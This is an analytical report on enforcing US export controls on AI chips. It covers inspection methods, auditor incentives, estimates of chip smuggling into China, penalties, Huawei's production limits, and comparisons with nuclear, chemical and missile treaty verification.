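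Software can now generate convincing video in real time, so the inspector has to make the session hard to fake. During a walkthrough, the inspector might ask someone to hold up a code, go to a particular rack or open a server without advance notice. Filming continuously from outside the building to the racks helps prevent staff from showing the same room for two different sites. The inspector should also control the encrypted connection, and the camera should contain a cryptographic certificate to prove that the video comes from it.

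Avellar and Grunewald would place each fixed camera within view of another, so that tampering with either is visible. They also suggest adding laser scanners around the equipment, since a cheat would then have to fool two different systems. The cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not on the market. An ordinary commercial model has suitable certificates, but Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that it embeds the time and location.

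Even with these precautions, a replica server looks the same as a real one on video. Video would probably have done worse than a visit against the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case, because a remote inspector cannot pick up a server or plug it in. The remedy is to choose chips during the session, have them sign a random number, and time their replies. Video is most useful for following up at sites that inspectors have already visited, or for deciding whether an odd reading from tracking software justifies a trip.

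### Who pays the auditor

Accredited auditors could greatly increase the number of visits. An auditing firm with an office in Kuala Lumpur could send two people to a data center there, while BIS might have to fly someone in. IAPS has proposed that BIS set standards and accredit firms, which would then carry out inspections for exporters and their customers.

If a data center chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest, because a firm that reports many violations will lose business to one that reports few. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but investors can sue them when a company collapses. Chip smuggling has no comparable victim with a reason to sue.

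Sellers that inspect their own customers have an even more direct conflict of interest, because they lose the sale if the result is bad. In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly deceived the manufacturer's own compliance team, and two of them worked for the manufacturer. Taiwan's *United Daily News* reports a pending case in which prosecutors say an Nvidia manager misled the company's checkers about whether a rented site could run 130 servers. Honest compliance staff can't do much if the colleagues they rely on for information want the deal to go through.

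BIS could reduce auditors' conflict of interest by assigning them itself and paying them from a fee on licenses. Auditors would report directly to BIS, which would repeat some of their inspections without warning. If BIS repeated one inspection in ten, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have about a 65% chance of having at least one of them checked. Losing accreditation would have to cost an auditing firm more than it could earn by being lenient.

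With those safeguards, using auditors is probably the most practical way to inspect ordinary sites in large numbers, leaving BIS officers for suspicious ones. Auditors would not solve the problem of access, because a government that objects to American inspectors may object just as much to a private firm that reports to BIS.

### Checks in China

BIS can inspect in China only with the Chinese government's consent. It sends its requests to China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visits and can send officials along. Because the ministry controls the date, a surprise visit is practically impossible. The ministry can also delay a visit indefinitely without formally refusing it.

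Lawmakers raised such delays at the February hearing. Peters said he had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for extended periods, but agreed that a delay of a year would be unreasonable. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a host government prevented a check for 60 days, it would start restricting the company, and that after another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List. Penalizing companies for their government's delays gives them a reason to press it to cooperate, though the policy has less effect on companies that have given up on American suppliers.

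The approvals for H200s and comparable chips could make these checks more important. If Tencent received all 150,000 chips it has clearance for, an inspector could find every chip in a random sample of 300 while as many as 1,500 were missing. A larger sample would lower that maximum but require a longer visit and more cooperation from the ministry.

Counting chips would also not show who uses them, which is the main concern with a licensed sale to China. Unlike chips diverted from Malaysia, these chips are allowed to be in China, but the military or another forbidden user might get access to them. To check for this, an inspector would need to see customer records and usage logs, which a Chinese company is much less likely to show an American official than a row of servers. BIS could make access to those records a condition of the license, but the Chinese government could forbid the company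 to comply. BIS should therefore settle the terms of access before the chips ship, while it can still refuse the sale.

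## Measuring smuggling and judging whether the controls work

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so researchers have to estimate the total from indirect evidence. They add up the chips reported in court cases and the press, survey sellers, compare different countries' trade statistics, and check whether companies can account for the chips they bought.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to measure chip smuggling. It estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

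### Adding up known cases

Epoch AI listed twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, ranging from a college student with six A100s to the Super Micro case. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, since many of the chips are more powerful than an H100. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, so an error about either company would change the total greatly.

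The model adjusts this list in several ways to produce an estimate. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that reached China but say that most of the $2.5 billion went there, so the model allows for anything from half to all of it. For Megaspeed, it allows for anything from none to all of the 50,000 chips that seem to be missing. It also assumes that about 80% of what reporters and prosecutors allege is accurate, and that they have found about 25% of all smuggling.

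A simplified version of the calculation uses the middle of each range:

- Super Micro 106,000 + Megaspeed 56,000 + all other cases 30,000 = 192,000
- 192,000 × 80% accuracy = about 153,000
- 153,000 / 25% detected = about 610,000

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which could be from 10% to 80% (a footnote in the same report gives 10% to 60%). The simplified calculation gives 190,000 with 80% detected and 1.5 million with 10% detected.

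The 25% figure comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Tax authorities can measure evasion by auditing people at random, including those nobody suspects. No one has done the same for exported chips. If BIS chose some of its inspection sites at random, it could replace the most important guess in the model with a measurement.

### Counting sellers

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so dealers there can advertise them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), sellers who stated their stock averaged 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards. These averages implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

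CNAS itself calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they only hope to obtain, and several dealers can advertise the same chips, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

CNAS therefore built a model from reported cases. It covers shell companies that buy small quantities of chips from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy large quantities and send some of the chips on. The median estimate was 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

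Epoch AI drew on this work for its estimate of the market. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Values near the middle, such as 75 dealers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. The possible totals range from fewer than 8,000 to 1.8 million. The model then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer.

For 2025, the estimate allows for 20 to 200 sellers, because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for some much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 and the *Financial Times* traced more than $1 billion of smuggled chips. The median for both years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

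### Comparing trade records

When one country sells servers to another, both should record the shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarizes this September 2026 finding, describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

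Trade figures can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Import values usually include freight and insurance, though these add only a few percent for something as valuable as a server. A bigger problem is that a country's export figures may exclude goods that only pass through its free trade zones. An ordinary Taiwanese server flown to China through Kuala Lumpur could then appear in China's import figures but not in Malaysia's export figures. Server totals also include machines without AI chips.

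Malaysian customs officers have found shipments that would produce such a gap. In October 2026 they seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). The paperwork described the servers as electric components. Officials suspect the same syndicate was behind five attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. A shipment like this would be missing from Malaysia's figures for servers, but the buyer could declare it correctly on arrival in China.

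If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers with the same mix and prices as in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Adding that number to the known cases could count some servers twice. The method also misses shipments that are falsely described at both ends. Some dealers told reporters that they labeled chips as tea or toys.

C4ADS (2026) searched individual records instead of national totals. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also searched six months of Chinese government records for purchases by universities and research institutions, most of which have ties to the government and the defense industry. The price per chip used earlier comes from the 56 chips found in that search, which were worth $1.7 million.

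These amounts are far smaller than the $3.2 billion gap, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents. But unlike national totals, its records identify companies that an investigator could start with. Two Hong Kong firms dominated the import side of the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Subtracting the chips that someone has seen

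The figure of 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips is the difference between two counts reported by Bloomberg. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, and Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips could be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse, on a ship or with a lawful buyer, so Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them were smuggled.

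Subtraction works reasonably well for one company if the missing share is large, but badly for the whole world. The median smuggling estimate of 660,000 is only about 3% of global AI computing power, so subtracting all the chips in known data centers from all the chips sold would work only if both totals were accurate to well within 3%. Public data isn't that accurate, though a chip registry could be.

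### How far to trust the combined figure

Epoch AI combined its estimates from cases and from sellers, giving more weight to the cases. The combined range is narrower than either original range. The narrower range is reasonable if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons, because their errors then partly cancel out. But five of the twelve cases also appear in the evidence on sellers, and both lists rely heavily on the same few newspapers, so the published range is probably too narrow.

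The table compares three estimates in H100-equivalents. Epoch converted the CNAS figure from numbers of chips. Medians for separate years need not add up to the median for both years combined.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | Not covered | Not covered | 13,000–599,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
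| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The similarity of these figures is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, took its 2024 figure from CNAS. When prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, that single case raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

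The two estimates that cover 2025 support the view that smuggling that year was large relative to China's total computing power. Smuggled chips would be about a fifth of that total at the bottom of Epoch's range and more than half at the top.

### What investigations reveal

Police and prosecutors can obtain evidence that researchers cannot. In December 2025 the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Two other businessmen were in custody, and the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash.

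The company exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) describes how the network allegedly used American warehouses to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan".

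The plea deal also gives a rare count of successful deliveries. Citing it, Epoch reports that investigators believe 1,776 chips reached China. At about $30,000 each, these would be worth $53 million, close to the $50 million the company received by wire from China. The chips that made up the other two-thirds of the $160 million may never have arrived. Adding up the headline values of court cases can therefore greatly overstate how much smugglers delivered.

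Prosecutions are a poor guide to trends in smuggling, because they depend on how hard investigators look and how long cases take. An opinion article in CyberScoop noted that prosecutors had charged six men in three weeks in spring 2026, but much of the alleged smuggling had happened a year or more earlier.

Reporters can still find chips that no court case mentions. In November 2026, Bloomberg found a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* explains that a Chinese company had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan, and the bank's filing included the serial number. A public warranty database listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer. Jensen Huang had claimed that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kg, were too big to smuggle.

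Gigabyte checked its records and found that it had legally shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The company has asked the customer for an explanation. One rack hardly changes the total, but the search required only a loan filing and a serial number, and the April estimate did not use loan filings.

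### Whether fines deter smugglers

BIS's recent penalties include about $252 million for Applied Materials, $95 million for Cadence and $36 million for Bosch. None of these cases was about smuggled AI chips. The Applied Materials penalty equals roughly three days of the company's sales, and the Cadence penalty about a week.

The maximum civil penalty is currently about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. One proposal would raise the limit to four times the value. Whether this would deter a smuggler depends on the profit and the chance of having to pay.

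Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and sells them in China for $150 million. Epoch AI reports that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Ignoring other costs, smuggling is profitable on average if the profit is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it:

| Who is deciding | Profit on $100 million of servers | Break-even chance, fine of 2× | Break-even chance, fine of 4× |
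|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler reselling at 1.5 times the price | $50 million | 25% | 12.5% |
| Smuggler reselling at twice the price | $100 million | 50% | 25% |
| Server builder with a 10% margin | $10 million | 5% | 2.5% |

Even if investigators detect a quarter of smuggling, a fine of four times the goods' value may not be enough to deter it, because detection often doesn't lead to payment. A shell company can close, and the United States can rarely collect from someone in China. Raising the fine makes no difference to smugglers who will never pay it. CNAS notes that smuggling American technology to China has rarely resulted in criminal or civil penalties.

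Server builders and distributors have assets and much lower profit margins, so fines should affect them more. Even the existing maximum fine should deter a builder that sees more than a 5% chance of paying it. But BIS has to prove the builder's "knowledge" of a customer's diversion.

Raising the chance of catching smugglers is therefore more promising than raising the fine. Someone who packs the boxes or arranges the loan may know about a scheme years before BIS does. CNAS proposes paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the US financial regulator does. The regulator's program has paid more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion.

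Criminal law can also punish smugglers who can't pay a fine. Those within reach of US authorities risk up to 20 years in prison, and seizing their chips, as in Operation Gatekeeper, costs them money even without a fine. But investigators need resources to build cases and seize chips. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement at the time.

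### China's share of computing power

Smuggling weakens the controls but does not show that they have failed. According to Epoch AI, China has ended up with about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including chips it made itself, and the United States with 72%.

ChinaTalk reaches a higher figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of 20 million, because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

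| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

Without the rented chips, China's share would be about 9%, close to Epoch's figure. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to roughly 2.8 million.

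Rented computing power is the largest source, and its size is the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies own around 16 million of the world's 20 million. They do not publish how much of that Chinese customers use, and the four largest would not tell ChinaTalk when it asked.

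ChinaTalk suggests that network delays make chips rented abroad unsuitable for large training runs by customers in China. One reader disputed this, with good reason. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and the customer only has to send the training data and collect the finished model. A large cluster in Malaysia may be almost as useful to AI developers as one in Shanghai.

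The November 2026 rule on remote access could restrict the practice and also produce better figures on it. License applications from data centers above the threshold should show BIS how much computing power their Chinese customers rent. If BIS published only the total, outsiders could check the estimates without learning who any company's customers are.

### Huawei and the Horinger data center

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, nearly double the 800,000 it made in 2025. Because these chips are weaker than Nvidia's H100, they amount to only 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, which amount to 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times Huawei's total. At that rate, Nvidia would take about ten days to produce as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all chips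 smuggled through 2025.

Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. US-backed restrictions on lithography machines are one reason. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of these chips, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million.

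Memory limits production even more. The estimate for 2026 depends on four sources:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory with lower bandwidth |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China will make for it in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

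Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates these limits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, company statements and other data that the site cost $6.4 billion, uses 170 megawatts for computing and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% as many as the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is also less energy-efficient, using about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.25 in a cluster of actual H100s.

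Horinger is projected to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. But new computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the site could nearly double in size and still fall further behind the rest of the world.

### Slowing China or helping its chip industry

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in AI computing power between the United States and China. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling lowers the real ratio. If it continued at the rate Epoch estimated for 2025, it would add 480,000 H100-equivalents to China's supply, more than half of what Huawei will produce.

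Legal sales could have a larger effect. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. The 879,000 H200s and comparable chips that the Commerce Department approved would roughly equal Huawei's output for 2026, though very few have shipped. CFR also claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, which imply that a 26-fold increase would have matched Nvidia in 2026.

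Opponents reply that the controls give Chinese companies a protected market and reduce American companies' sales. Gregory Allen of CSIS testified to Congress that Nvidia had disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year to October 2023, when the A800 and H800 were still legal. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s in China and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The article also reports a Huawei executive's view that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions.

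The executive's claim looks premature given how much foreign memory Huawei still needs. But Chinese chips are becoming more useful. They have begun to run popular AI models and to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Once developers have adapted their software to Huawei's chips, they may not return to Nvidia even if they can.

The cost to Nvidia has been modest so far. Its data-center computing revenue was $33.8 billion in the quarter when H20 sales collapsed, 50% more than a year earlier, and it sold about $650 million of H20s outside China. As long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell much of its output elsewhere. Losing sales in China would matter more in a downturn. Ending the controls would not bring back all of those sales, because the Chinese government discourages companies from buying American chips.

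Both sides can be partly right, because they are often talking about different controls. Restrictions on selling chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many it can make. Memory is currently the tighter limit, so extra demand does little to increase Huawei's output, but it gives Huawei and its suppliers more money and a stronger reason to invest, which could matter a great deal by the 2030s.

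China was also trying to build its own chip industry long before October 2022, and set up a large state investment fund for the purpose in 2014. The growth of Huawei's sales therefore doesn't show how much the controls sped up the industry's growth. A better test would compare Chinese firms' gains in market share for AI chips with their gains for types of chips that the United States does not restrict. If they gained share just as quickly in both, the controls probably did not speed them up much.

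If Huawei's output stalls in 2027 once the foreign memory is gone, that would support the view that the controls on memory and equipment work. If it keeps doubling, either Chinese memory makers are progressing faster than Epoch expects or smugglers are supplying much more HBM. Taking apart a sample of the chips would show which, by identifying who made the memory. Researchers have already found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the Ascend 910C this way.

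The chips used to train Chinese models are another source of evidence. CNAS counted 22 notable models trained entirely in China by 2025, only two of which used Chinese chips. A large increase in the share using Chinese chips would suggest that Huawei's had become an acceptable substitute, especially if developers chose them when Nvidia's were also available.

Black-market prices are useful if someone also tracks how many chips are smuggled. A smuggled chip that sells for twice the manufacturer's price is a sign that the controls have made chips scarce. If the price fell while smuggling grew, the controls would be letting more chips through. If both fell, buyers would probably have found an alternative, such as Chinese chips or rented ones. The evidence from 2024 was mixed. Dealers were charging high prices for some large orders, but the *Financial Times* reported in September that Nvidia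 chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

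## What nuclear, chemical and missile inspections have shown

Inspectors have checked nuclear material since around 1960, missiles since the late 1980s and chemical plants worldwide since 1997, but AI chips for only a few years. Some of the older inspection methods work well, but inspectors using one of them missed a secret weapons program for years.

### Nuclear safeguards

Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire nuclear weapons. They must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose checks on that material are called safeguards.

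A nuclear plant accounts for its material much as a shop accounts for its stock. The amount at the start of a period, plus whatever arrived or was produced, minus whatever left, should equal the amount at the end. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the government's reports, then count, weigh and sample the material themselves. They also install cameras and seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them. If the seals are intact and the cameras recorded nothing unusual, the inspectors don't need to measure everything again on the next visit.

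The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a particular amount of nuclear material within a particular time, because no inspector can rule out the loss of a few grams. The amount, known as a significant quantity, is roughly what a country would need to make one nuclear bomb, including what it would lose in manufacturing. The time depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already prepared everything else. The table combines the IAEA's estimates of how long this conversion would take with the detection goals in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

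| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in chemical compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

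Iran's stockpile shows how these goals determine the inspection schedule. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. It contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, so inspectors should verify it every month. They visit Iran's power reactor at Bushehr only every three months, the goal for plutonium in used fuel.

The monthly checks stopped when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By 30 July the IAEA was reminding Iran that verification was overdue (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). In September 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). By mid-November inspectors had missed about 17 monthly checks and still did not know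 where the stockpile was (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). Because the checks had a fixed schedule, the agency could object within weeks, but it cannot enter the sites without Iran's consent.

Critics consider the goals too lenient. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the significant quantities for weapon-usable material should be about eight times smaller, or roughly 1 kg for plutonium. The monthly goal is also longer than the agency's own estimate of the time a country needs to make bomb parts from metal, so a country that took the metal just after a visit could finish the parts before the next one.

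Measurement error also limits the accounts, especially at plants that handle powders and liquids. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Someone who removed a little at a time could hope the loss would look like measurement error.

The IAEA relies partly on surprise to make cheating harder. At some plants the operator enters its activities in an electronic "mailbox", which time-stamps each entry and prevents later changes. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and compare the entries with what they find. By the end of 2013 the agency could also carry out unannounced inspections at 50 facilities, and 278 camera and radiation systems were sending data to its headquarters.

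### Iraq's secret program

Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on material and sites that governments had declared. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared reactor fuel there and the accounts in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites elsewhere.

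After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and within months they uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program with help from a defector and foreign intelligence. They later learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel before inspectors could react, but the war interrupted the work.

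The earlier inspectors had counted the declared fuel correctly but had not looked for anything else. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) find that the most significant changes to safeguards came after 1991 and altered the basic approach to verification. The IAEA now tries to establish that a country's declaration is complete as well as correct.

The International Atomic Energy Agency expanded its nuclear inspections partly through the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A country that adopts it must also declare things like uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for tiny particles, which can reveal undeclared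 enrichment.

The agency also began to plan inspections for a whole country instead of one plant at a time. Under this "state-level" approach, analysts work out how the country could obtain material for one bomb. For example, it could take used fuel from a declared reactor, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared laboratory, and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The agency then chooses checks that could detect each step. The analysts assess what the country is technically able to do, without judging whether it intends to.

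If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a country with an Additional Protocol, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It can then inspect some plants there less intensively. According to the European Union, the IAEA has drawn this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63.

Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since then and cannot tell how many centrifuges Iran has. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran announced the day before the 2025 attacks began.

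### Routine and challenge inspections of chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons employs about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* During routine inspections, they check that a plant's activities match its declaration and that it is not making banned chemicals. How strict the inspections are depends on the chemical's schedule, from the strictest, which includes the nerve agent sarin, to the least strict, which includes phosphorus trichloride.

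Routine inspections cover only declared plants. A challenge inspection can take place anywhere in a member state, including at a military base, and follows a tight timetable:

1. A member that suspects another names the site and explains its concern to the OPCW.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires the votes of three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31.
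3. The OPCW notifies the accused country at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive there.
4. The country must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. While they wait, they can monitor vehicles leaving the site.
5. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours inside, unless the country agrees to more.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused country must give enough access to establish the facts about the suspected violation, but it may protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the convention. This compromise is called "managed access". Staff can remove confidential papers, cover equipment, and log off computers before the inspectors enter a room. They can limit sample analysis to checking for banned or controlled chemicals, so that nobody learns the recipe for a commercial product. If a building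 is too sensitive to show in full, inspectors can choose a few of its rooms at random to inspect.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No country has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although several have accused others of violations. The OPCW has held only practice runs, including one in the United States in 2001.

Requesting an inspection means making a formal accusation, which can damage relations and invite a similar request in return. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government would appear innocent, even if it had just removed the evidence. It would have time to do so, because the timetable allows up to five days between the minimum notice and access. Governments can also raise a suspicion privately, which carries less diplomatic risk.

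Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that countries do not use challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. A likely reason is that accusers fear the ally's reaction, or expect the ally to dismiss whatever the inspectors find. The ally cannot veto the inspection on its own, since stopping one takes 31 votes.

Syria, which Russia supported, is the most prominent case. A week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and that one of the targets was a questionable choice. If they had requested an inspection right after the chemical attack, inspectors could have entered a suspected site at about the time of the bombing, but Syria would have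 had several days to clear it.

For Syria, the OPCW instead set up a team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. In 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to blame Syrian government forces for several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally charged a member with violating the ban on using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. No single government had to make the accusation, but it came three years after the attacks.

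Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, because a country planning a secret plant can't rule one out. But it has less reason to worry the longer they go unused.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A Soviet factory in Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and was still allowed to make the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a similar first stage. American satellite photographs could show a container leaving the factory, but not which missile was inside.

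The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and monitor its exits. When a vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 came out, they could measure it and its cargo. They later used an X-ray machine, and they could have a missile container opened up to eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at the Hercules plant near Salt Lake City, which had made motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile.

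Gate inspections protected secrets well, because the inspectors did not have to enter the factory or see how it made missiles. Each side also accepted the same intrusion it imposed on the other. But monitoring one factory reveals nothing about the rest of the country, so the treaty also provided for visits to missile bases and banned interference with each side's satellites.

American inspectors monitored Votkinsk for 13 years under the INF Treaty, the figure Andersson Sundén and colleagues give, and stayed until December 2009 under START, a treaty on longer-range missiles. The INF Treaty's ban on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but its inspection rights expired in 2001. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of having developed a banned missile in the meantime. A different Russian company had designed that missile, so monitors at Votkinsk might have missed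 it even if INF inspections had continued.

### Who inspects under different treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked for patterns in an Uppsala University database of arms control agreements, which lists 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspect each other in 95% of cases, and an international body inspects in 5%. In treaties with more members, an international body inspects in 47% of cases.

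The 47% figure is easy to overstate, because an international body does not do the inspecting in just over half of the cases. The counts are also small, since the percentages fit 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-country treaties and 18 of 38 in the others. One treaty can contribute several mechanisms, so the 18 may come from only a few organizations. The database records what treaties provide for, so it cannot show which type of inspector catches more violations.

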